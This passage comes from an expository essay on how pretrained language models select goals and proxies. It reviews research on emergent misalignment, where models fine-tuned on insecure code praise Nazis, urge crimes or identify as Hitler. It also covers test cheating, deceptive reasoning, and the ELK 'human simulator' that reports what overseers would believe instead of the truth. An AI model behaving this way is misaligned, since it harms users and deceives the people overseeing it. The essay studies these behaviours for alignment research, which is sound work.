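The researchers also measure only the length of the final program, not how hard it was to find, so a goal such as the parity of ten learned features could have low task complexity and still be very hard to learn. At least for the programs in these experiments, ordinary training and prompting methods were enough to find them.

### Reward models as small additions

Another argument for the reply starts from how developers train language models on human judgements. They often build a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, and train it on pairs of responses where a person has marked the better one. They usually start with a pretrained language model and add a small final part that turns the model's internal features into a single number. This part works well despite being tiny compared with the rest. In a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 features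 in its last layer, the added part can consist of 4,096 weights, which take up 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, while the whole model takes up 16 gigabytes.

According to this argument, a system that understands text can judge outcomes by human standards fairly easily. People constantly discuss their values, so a model learns about those values while learning to predict what people write. Supporters add that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it.

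This supports the claim that values have a short conditional description, though less strongly than it might seem from the 8 kilobytes. Developers often fine-tune the rest of the network along with the small addition, and the changes to those billions of parameters are part of the description too. As with faces, good results on typical responses don't guarantee that the highest-scoring response is good.

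People can check a proof easily because a valid proof makes each step explicit. A plan for running a hospital doesn't come with such steps, so judging it requires predicting how patients and staff will respond, as well as knowing which effects would be good.

### Do a few directions capture preferences?

In 2025, several researchers reported that human preferences take up surprisingly few dimensions inside a language model. A model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* in this space is a weighted sum of those numbers. If a model's preferences lie along one direction, the better of two responses is the one farther along it.

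In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 pairs of responses and, for each pair, subtracted the model's representation of the worse response from that of the better one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most. On a general test of reward models, the first direction alone was about as accurate as a trained scoring layer, at 73.5% versus 73.3% for a smaller model and 86.9% versus 86.2% for a larger one.

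Other preferences, however, needed other directions. For humour, the smaller model's trained scoring layer identified the better response 69% of the time, while the best of the first 100 directions did so 96% of the time. For user-friendliness, the figures were 51% and 80%. Picking the best of 100 directions on a test with just over 80 examples inflates these scores somewhat, but the best of 100 random guessers would score only about 65%, so most of the gain is probably real. A single direction can therefore work well on average but miss things people care about.

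Both of these models had also been trained as reward models before Luo and colleagues analysed them. That training strongly pushes the last layer to arrange responses by quality, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining on text alone would produce the same direction.

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared a pretrained language model with 1 billion parameters to a version that its developers had trained to follow instructions. Chaudhury ran both on 80 pairs of responses and copied internal activity from the trained version into the original, one layer at a time. Copying only the four strongest components of one layer's activity had nearly the same effect on the original model's preferences as copying all of it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four components are the strongest in the trained model's activity as a whole, rather than in the difference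 between the two models. The paper also gives their share of the total variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. If the second figure is right, the experiment copied almost all of the layer's activity, so the similar effect is unsurprising.

Some of the apparent simplicity comes from how language models produce words. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes direct preference optimization, a common method of training on pairs of responses, as approximately adding a single direction to a model's internal state. The starting point is a piece of algebra. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final internal state $h$ by a list of numbers $e$ for that word. The difference in log-probability between a preferred word and a rejected one is therefore

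$$h\cdot(e_{\text{preferred}}-e_{\text{rejected}})$$

For any two words, one direction is enough to favour the first over the second, even if the first is a lie and the second is the truth. The existence of such a direction is therefore not evidence about whether human values are simple.

A few directions may also capture something other than values. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often label, such as "flattery" or "code syntax". They trained a small add-on to strengthen or weaken these features so that the model would favour the preferred responses in a standard preference dataset. The add-on changed an average of 95 features at a time in a model with 2 billion parameters and 58 in one with 9 billion.

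They then switched off its effect on some kinds of feature and measured how much the training loss rose.

| Features switched off | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Ethics, safety and honesty | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Features such as lists and punctuation accounted for most of the improvement in the smaller model, and they also mattered more than the other features in the larger one. An automated process produced the labels, and in some cases it agreed only moderately well with people's labels, but the gap in the smaller model is large. A short description of what this preference data rewards might therefore mostly describe good formatting, which is a proxy for a good answer.

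### The elephant objection

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses Luo's and Chaudhury's findings to argue that people's values are learnable only because they have few dimensions. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* supports this with a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. It concerns a learner that watches an expert and tries to do as well as the expert by the expert's own standards. If those standards are a weighted sum of $k$ features, it is enough to watch

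$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, and $\gamma$ is closer to 1 the further ahead the learner has to look. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives about 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for ten.

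The formula gives a number that is always enough, and a learner may need far fewer than 20 billion. The post treats that figure as a minimum when it concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless. More importantly, the formula applies only to a learner that already has all $k$ features and just has to work out how the expert weighs them. It leaves out whatever it takes to learn the features themselves.

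A commenter on the post makes a related objection. A language model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant" as well, but that doesn't make elephants simple. Nobody could explain them to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number, because the number means something only to a system that already knows what elephants are. A direction for "good" likewise relies on everything the model has learned about goodness, so it is no evidence that goodness has a short description.

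The same objection applies to other work that describes preferences with a few numbers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) represents each user's preferences as a weighted sum of a small set of base scores. Each user needs only a few weights, but a neural network has to compute the base scores from the text, and its parameters hold most of the information. Even a single direction can take many numbers to specify, since an arbitrary direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096. The 20 bits in the parity example are enough only because the goal is one item on a fixed list of a million.

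Another commenter replies that the length still has a limit. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes and contains a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it has learned. An ordinary description of that approximation can therefore be no longer than 8 gigabytes. The first commenter agrees that the length is limited but denies that it is small. He also rejects the post's suggestion that simple reward signals in the brain must lead to simple values, because what a mind learns also depends on its experience.

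The second commenter expects that fewer than ten directions would account for about 95% of the variation in how people rate actions. That may be true, but the remaining 5% could matter a great deal, because this measure, like an average score, gives little weight to anything that rarely varies, such as conscious experience.

### Which kind of simplicity matters for later training?

How easily a pretrained model learns a goal depends on how the goal relates to the features the model already computes, because gradient descent starts from the parameters that pretraining produced. An elephant is very hard to define in terms of pixels, but if a network can already recognize elephants, a few examples may be enough to teach it to sort photographs by whether they contain one. The elephant objection is therefore right about ordinary description length, but that is the wrong measure for predicting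 what a pretrained model will learn next.

Conditional description length is a better guide to how hard a goal is to learn, but it can also mislead, as the parity of ten learned features shows. The best predictor is probably whether each part of the goal has its own signal when the goal is expressed in learned features. This is the condition from the earlier comparison of sums and parities, applied to learned features instead of raw bits. A goal that matches one learned feature, or a weighted sum of several, should be easy to learn. A goal that depends on an intricate combination of them may be hard to learn even if its description is short.

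So the first premise of the argument about proxies, that human values have a long description, can be true without making those values slow to learn in later training. The premise still matters when a system learns its concepts and its goal at the same time, as the CoinRun agent did.

A concept's long description also affects how well the model learns it. Later training can select a learned concept in a few bits, but it selects the model's version, including any mistakes. Suppose a model has learned about freedom mostly from people who complain about losing it. Its concept may fit protests and prison sentences well but miss a population that has lost its freedom so gradually that nobody complains. This concept would be just as easy to select as part of the goal as an accurate one, and correcting it would take examples that show the difference.

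## Which rule do pretrained models adopt when a simpler one also fits?

A pretrained model can have the right concept and still not use it. If the examples in later training fit both a rule based on that concept and a cruder rule, the model may adopt the cruder one. Researchers first tested this with grammar, because it is easy to write sentences that fit two rules at once.

### Grammar or surface patterns?

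In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned language models to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Training sentences in the second class lacked "the", and their "-ing" verbs were in subordinate clauses. A model could sort these sentences perfectly by checking whether the main verb ended in "-ing", or just by looking for "the". In the test sentences, the two rules always gave opposite answers.

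The researchers paired four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length and capital letters, to make 20 tasks. They scored each model from 1 (it always follows the grammatical rule) to −1 (it always follows the surface rule). The models were 13 versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in missing words. Twelve were newly pretrained, three on each of four amounts of text. The other was the published RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

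In some runs, the researchers replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with disambiguating examples that fitted only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly at 0% |

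When no examples distinguished the two rules, the 12 new models mostly followed the surface rule. Only the published RoBERTa favored the grammatical rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

Even the weaker models had learned some grammar. When the researchers tested each feature without a rival, nearly every model learned nearly every feature, although models pretrained on 10 million words or fewer had trouble with two of the grammatical ones. So models could detect a feature long before they preferred to use it. Similarly, refitting the last layer of the bit-string networks revealed a core feature that their predictions hardly used.

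The amount of pretraining may not fully explain the last row of the table. The published RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages, while the other models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books. Results also varied a lot by surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even with no disambiguating examples, but they relied much more on capital letters than on grammar.

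### What decides which rule wins?

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether two numbers could predict which rule a model adopts. The first was the share of training examples that distinguish the two rules, and the second was how *extractable* each feature was, meaning how easily the model could learn to detect it from its existing representation of the text.

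To measure extractability, they trained the model to detect one feature, using successive blocks of labelled examples. Before training on each block, they counted the bits needed to correct the model's predictions for it. The total is small if the model learns the feature quickly. Like the task complexity of maths and translation, this total is a practical estimate of description length given a particular model, but it also reflects how easily the model learns.

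The first experiment used a small network with no pretraining to classify lists of ten numbers. The surface rule was always "the list contains a 2". When the intended rule was the equally detectable "the list contains a 1", the network learned it even though only 0.1% of the examples were disambiguating. A harder intended rule, "the first number equals the last", took about 400,000 bits, compared with under 400 for the surface rule. The network failed to learn this harder rule independently of the surface rule, even when a large share of the examples were disambiguating.

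Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with 20 different pairings of a grammatical rule and a surface rule. For each pairing they recorded the lowest share of disambiguating examples at which the model became nearly perfect. The more extractable the grammatical feature was relative to the surface feature, the fewer such examples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. (A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and runs from −1 to 1.)

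When the grammatical feature was easier to extract, models used it even with no disambiguating examples. This matters for the claim that training will never find the intended goal if a proxy fits every case. In the bit-string model, a network with no disambiguating examples learned the proxy because the proxy was easier. A pretrained model given no such examples may learn the intended rule instead, if pretraining has made that rule easier.

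The result is a correlation, though, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish a cause. They measured extractability by training the model on each feature separately, so the result shows that a model tends to use a feature that is easy to learn alone over another that also fits the training data. It doesn't explain why some features are easier to learn.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the test to reinforcement learning and reports the same bias. This makes the earlier findings more relevant to current systems, but none of these experiments involves goals. A model can learn to label sentences by grammar rather than capital letters without pursuing a goal.

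### Training on insecure code

An accidental discovery provided evidence about larger models and moral traits. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

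Its behavior also changed outside of coding. When the researchers asked it open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time. It claimed that AIs should enslave humans, recommended crimes and praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. After the same training, the later GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

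Every training example is a coding request, so two rules fit the data equally well. The narrow one is "write insecure code when someone asks for code, and otherwise behave as before". The general one is something like "be malicious".

Fine-tuning didn't have this effect when the code was secure, or when the code was the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, since only an assistant with bad intentions would add flaws to code without saying so. They also found the effect in a model with no post-training, so safety training can't be its only source.

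This is evidence about how a trait spreads. Betley and colleagues distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralization because the bad behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any one goal. A model that praises dictators in one answer and recommends fraud in the next may have no plan connecting the two.

### Why is the general rule easier to learn?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two rules directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a broadly misaligned model. To get one that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, they had to add a penalty to the loss:

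$$L = L_{\text{advice}} + \beta D$$

Here $L_{\text{advice}}$ is the usual loss on the bad advice, $D$ measures how far the model's answers on other topics have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty worked, so the model can represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

They then compared the parameter changes that produced each kind of model. The general change was more *efficient*, meaning that it achieved a lower loss on the medical data when they scaled both changes to the same size. It was also more *stable*, meaning that the loss rose less when they added random noise to it. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment.

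Stability resembles the local learning coefficient. Both start from the parameters of a pretrained model, so they measure what is simple for a model that has already learned a lot.

Another result is consistent with this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice while varying the schedule by which the learning rate rose and fell. According to the abstract, none of the 29 schedules they tried improved behaviour on other topics without raising the training loss. They didn't penalize changes on other topics, so this shows only that the narrow rule is hard to reach by varying the schedule.

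A very small change to a model can also produce general misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues induced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by adding *rank-1 adapters* to nine layers. Each adapter changes a large table of parameters using only two lists of numbers, and the adapters together contain fewer than a million numbers.

The model adopts the rule that is simpler in terms of its own concepts, which here is the general rule. A pretrained model already has a feature that represents malicious people, because its training data includes a great deal of text about them. The general rule only requires turning that feature up, while the narrow rule also requires a condition that limits the change to medical topics. By most outside measures, the narrow rule is the simpler change, because it leaves nearly all of the model's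 behaviour as it was, while the general rule alters its answers about politics, money, history and much else.

Owain Evans, who worked with Betley on the original experiments, gives a similar explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot plays a character, the assistant, and fine-tuning changes the model's idea of who that character is. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{examples}) \propto P(\text{character})\,P(\text{examples}\mid\text{character})$$

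A generally malicious assistant and one that is malicious only about Python would both write the insecure code, so the last factor is about the same for each, and the difference comes from the first. Pretraining text contains plenty of people who are unpleasant in many ways, and very few who are kind and honest about everything except code. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

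In another of Evans's experiments, his team fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The training data left out politics and never mentioned Hitler's name, but the model began to identify as Hitler and to express his political views. A single concept accounts for all 90 answers if the model already knows who Hitler was, whereas a system with no knowledge of history would have to learn them as unrelated facts.

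### What disambiguating examples rule out

Disambiguating examples can stop a trait from spreading, but only in the directions they cover. Evans describes a dataset in which recipes with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. The normal recipes contradict the rule "be malicious everywhere", and the fine-tuned model behaved well on most topics. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry.

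The model had therefore learned to be malicious only in conversations about the sea, whether or not they were recipes. The training data didn't contradict this, because it contained no harmless conversations about the sea that weren't recipes. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss the problem, since few of them mention the sea.

Surface features can also affect the outcome in these larger models. Researchers had noticed that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), this was largely because the answers in the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, so the difference in length had made the change in behaviour look much more lasting than it was.

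### Is it really one general trait?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the model doesn't simply become an evil character. If it did, it should behave badly on every topic that gives it the chance. They took 822 real user prompts that could be answered maliciously and measured, before fine-tuning, how similar the model's internal state for each one was to its average state for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts furthest from the training data drew the least malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

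A simple calculation suggests why distance matters. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights, and one step of gradient descent adjusts those weights on $n$ training examples with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The layer's output for a new input $x$ then changes by

$$-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(x_i\cdot x)\;\approx\;-\eta\,n\,g\,(\mu\cdot x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output for example $i$, and $\mu$ is the average training input. The approximation holds if every example pushes the output in about the same direction $g$, as examples of the same bad behaviour plausibly do. Inputs that resemble the training average therefore change most. Real fine-tuning has many steps and many layers, so this is only a rough guide.

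The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well a single answer can be predicted, because Li and colleagues averaged the malice scores over groups of up to 20 similar prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best layer for each model. But the pattern appeared across many layers. Models told in a prompt to act evil did not show it consistently, and their average correlation was only −0.08. They are therefore a poor guide to models that have learned bad behaviour from examples.

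Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data, turning bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by about half on average. In one model, they compared the directions in its internal state that were associated with misalignment after different kinds of training. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

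So there probably isn't a single "evil" feature that every kind of bad training strengthens. This weakens the simplest version of the explanation from characters, but not the broader point that simplicity depends on the model's representation, because that representation determines which situations count as similar to the training data.

The effect also varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training topic. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

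$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model behaves badly every time.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The two newest models have the lowest scores, possibly for reasons other than better alignment. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left some of the parts that combine information across words unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since the model also got worse at maths and following instructions. The researchers ran each combination only once.

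Averages also don't show which behaviours change. Across the eight models, those trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the questions from the original experiments, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. A model can therefore learn a "general" rule that is broader than its training topic but covers only some kinds of bad behaviour.

### Can good behaviour spread in the same way?

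This mechanism could spread good traits as well as bad ones. If the training examples show an assistant admitting a mistake about medicine, "be honest" may be a simpler rule for the model than "be honest about medicine". Evans expects narrow training on ethical behaviour to spread too, but he notes that almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a very particular kind of alignment and need it to be extremely reliable. A model with a general tendency towards goodness might still get the details of that alignment wrong.

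The largest test so far is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model generated difficult conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had criteria for a good answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one model on 5% such conversations and 95% standard material. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard material only.

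The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate alignment tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including several that had nothing to do with health:

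| Test (higher is better) | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| General alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Betley and colleagues' misalignment test | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, the model must have learned something broader than a rule limited to health, because such a rule would not have reduced cheating on code.

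It is less clear whether the model learned a better *goal*. The criteria rewarded answers that were careful and open about uncertainty, and a model could learn to give such answers because graders like them. The coding result is some evidence against this, since a model whose only goal was high marks would have a reason to cheat. But with a score of 0.4, the model still cheated a lot.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how easily a bad instruction could undo the training. They told both models to play a medical adviser who gives harmful advice. On five health tests, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model also held up better after further fine-tuning on bad medical answers. This persistence is closer to what a stable goal would produce, though the training could equally have created a habit that is hard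 to remove.

There is also little sign that one trait underlies all good behaviour. Across a range of OpenAI's models, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment tests was 0.107. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Noise probably weakens the correlations somewhat, but a model's result on one test is usually a poor predictor of its result on another.

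### Predicting which values spread together

If training on one value affects others, developers would like to know in advance which ones. One approach uses *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal state that correspond to traits such as honesty. To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average internal state for the opposite from the average for the trait. Adding the vector to the model's internal state strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Betley and colleagues note that such vectors can also increase or reduce emergent misalignment.

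A 2026 *may research note* on the values of language models tests whether these vectors predict how training spreads. It covers nine rules taken from AI companies' published guidelines, such as "don't tell white lies", "don't use stereotypes" and "don't affirm delusions". For each rule, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on situations where the rule conflicted with another value, such as the user's autonomy. Each of the nine models was then given the same kind of test on the other eight rules, which gives 72 pairs of trained and tested rules.

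For each pair, the note compares the similarity of the two persona vectors with how much training on one rule increased support for the other. The rank correlation was about 0.32, higher than when comparing the rules' wording, so the model's internal representation of a value carries information that the text of the rule doesn't. The correlation rose to about 0.63 when the predictions came from training a different model on the same nine rules and measuring how support spread between them, which takes more compute. Even repeating the experiment with a different random split of the data gave only about 0.8.

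The vectors therefore help, but not much. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in rank, compared with 40% for a correlation of 0.63. If the 72 pairs were independent, the true value behind the 0.32 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same nine rules recur across the pairs. The most successful vectors were also found using prompts similar to those used to test them.

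The method also can't detect one-way effects between values, because the similarity of two vectors is the same in both directions. Training a model to be honest might make it fairer, for example, without fairness training making it more honest. The note also measures which value a model favours in written dilemmas, and a model could favour honesty in every one of them without having honesty as a goal that it would act on over a long task.

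## Are rival goals just as easy to point to?

A language model that has learned what people want has also learned what raters approve of, what gets a high score, and what an instruction literally means. Predicting text requires all of these concepts, because people write about flattery, exam technique and lawyers who exploit badly worded contracts. If pretraining makes the intended goal easy to select, it probably makes these proxies easy to select too.

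A *pointer* is the part of a system that selects a concept in its world model as its goal. If the world model already contains the concept, the goal's description length conditional on that model is roughly the length of its pointer. This answers the worry that human values are too complex, in absolute terms, for later training to find. But training selects among goals, so what matters is whether the intended goal is easier or harder to point to than its rivals.

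### When two pointers cost about the same

In the example with a million learned features, a pointer took about 20 bits. Suppose the pointer to the intended goal takes 20 bits and the pointer to "what raters approve of" takes 18. If a learner gives each goal a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its pointer in bits, the proxy starts out four times as likely as the intended goal.

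One example on which the two goals disagree can reverse this. Suppose each goal assigns a probability of 90% to the answer it favours and 10% to the other. One such example, correctly labelled, multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by nine, making it 2.25 times as likely as the proxy. If the learner had to describe both goals from scratch, using 8,000 bits for the intended goal and 1,000 for the proxy, it would need about 2,200 such examples to make the two equally likely.

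So a good world model can greatly reduce a proxy's simplicity advantage over the intended goal. But if no training example distinguishes the two, their relative odds never change, and an advantage of just two bits is enough to keep the proxy more likely.

Gradient descent doesn't assign probabilities to goals, but small differences can matter there too. Suppose a system's output is

$$w_g f_g + w_p f_p$$

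where $f_g$ is a learned feature for the intended goal, $f_p$ is one for the proxy, and training adjusts only the two weights. The right output is $f_g$, and the loss is the squared error. If the two features are equal in every training case, both weights get exactly the same update at every step, so the gap between them stays whatever it was at the start. Training stops once the weights add up to 1, because the error is then zero.

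The table shows how much each feature contributes to the output at the end of training. Both weights start at zero unless the table gives another value.

| Difference between the two goals | Intended goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Goal's weight starts at 0.1, proxy's at 0.5 | 30% | 70% |
| Proxy's feature is twice as large | 20% | 80% |
| None, but the features are opposite in 1% of cases | 100% | 0% |

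The third row is more lopsided than one might expect because doubling a feature's size doubles both the updates to its weight and the effect of each unit of that weight. In the last row, the system learns the intended goal, but slowly. The sum of the weights approaches its correct value 99 times as fast as their difference does, so for much of training the system performs well on ordinary cases but does not clearly favor either goal when they conflict.

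Real systems have many more than two features, and training changes the features as well as the weights. But the example shows how a model can learn a proxy instead of the intended goal even when the proxy isn't simpler in any deep sense. The proxy's feature may only be slightly stronger, or have a slightly higher weight left over from earlier training.

### Truthful answers or the answers people expect?

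At the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined one such competition. In their main example, an AI operates a vault that contains a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a video from the vault's camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can give reliable answers only in simple cases where the video makes clear what happened, so the reporter trains on those.

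*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two very different reporters that would answer all the training questions correctly. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor's internal state represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

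The direct translator needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. A complexity penalty favours whichever is simpler. If the predictor's concepts are close to ours, the dictionary can be short, but if it represents the room as atoms, even "diamond" may need a long definition. As the predictor gets larger and stranger, the dictionary can keep growing while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, and beyond some point the penalty favours the human simulator.

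Penalizing computation is more promising, because the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason about the video from scratch. But if the predictor tracks $10^{13}$ variables, finding the relevant ones could take longer than imitating a person's fairly simple reasoning.

Another proposal is to penalize reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's computation, such as the finished video, because the direct translator should be able to answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. But suppose the thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter that answers as soon as either question is settled will say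 "safe" before the direct translator can answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case where it fails, however unlikely. They also assume that the predictor reasons with an explicit network of probabilities and that the labels contain no errors. Errors would favour the human simulator, which reproduces them. Their counterexamples therefore show that these penalties don't guarantee a truthful reporter, but give little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce one.

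Pretraining on human text gives the system a model of human reasoning, so the human simulator needs only a pointer to that model instead of containing its own. But pretraining probably also gives the system concepts closer to human ones, which makes the dictionary shorter. We can't tell from the complexity argument alone which effect is larger.

### Can simplicity recover what a person wants?

Whether the diamond is in the room is at least a matter of fact. If the goal is "do what this person wants", the system also needs the right concept of what the person wants, and a preference for simple explanations may not lead it to that concept.

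Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. Call this complete description of behaviour $\pi$. The observer wants to divide it into a reward function $R$, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's mistakes and biases. A pair fits if

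$$p(R)=\pi$$

Many pairs fit perfectly, and several of them are very short once $\pi$ is known:

| Planner | Reward function | Implied description of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces $\pi$, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake |
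| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always does it |

There is also an exact opposite of the correct pair. Let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what $p$ would do. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so a person who wants $R$ and pursues it imperfectly behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it. Reversing two signs adds only a few bits to a program. An AI that maximized the wrong one of these reward functions would do the worst thing possible by the person's standards, and the lengths of the two descriptions provide almost no reason to prefer the right one.

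This part of the result assumes a programming language that can briefly express operations such as a change of sign. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name, but only if they already knew the correct pair. The result also holds if the measure of complexity includes running time, at least for planners that can read a reward function's program.

The other part of the argument is less secure. Simplicity favours the pairs in the table only if the correct pair is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. Their main reason is that the correct pair contains information about which behaviours are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to contain many such details.

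But a long description of a person's biases could still be part of the *shortest* way to generate their behaviour. Similarly, in physics, a single law that lists every event would fit the history of the universe perfectly, but the usual laws and starting conditions are presumably much shorter. If people choose actions by pursuing fairly stable aims in biased ways, the correct pair of aims and biases might also be shorter than any description that only lists what they do. Even then, the pair with both signs reversed would be almost as short, so the conjecture matters less for that case.

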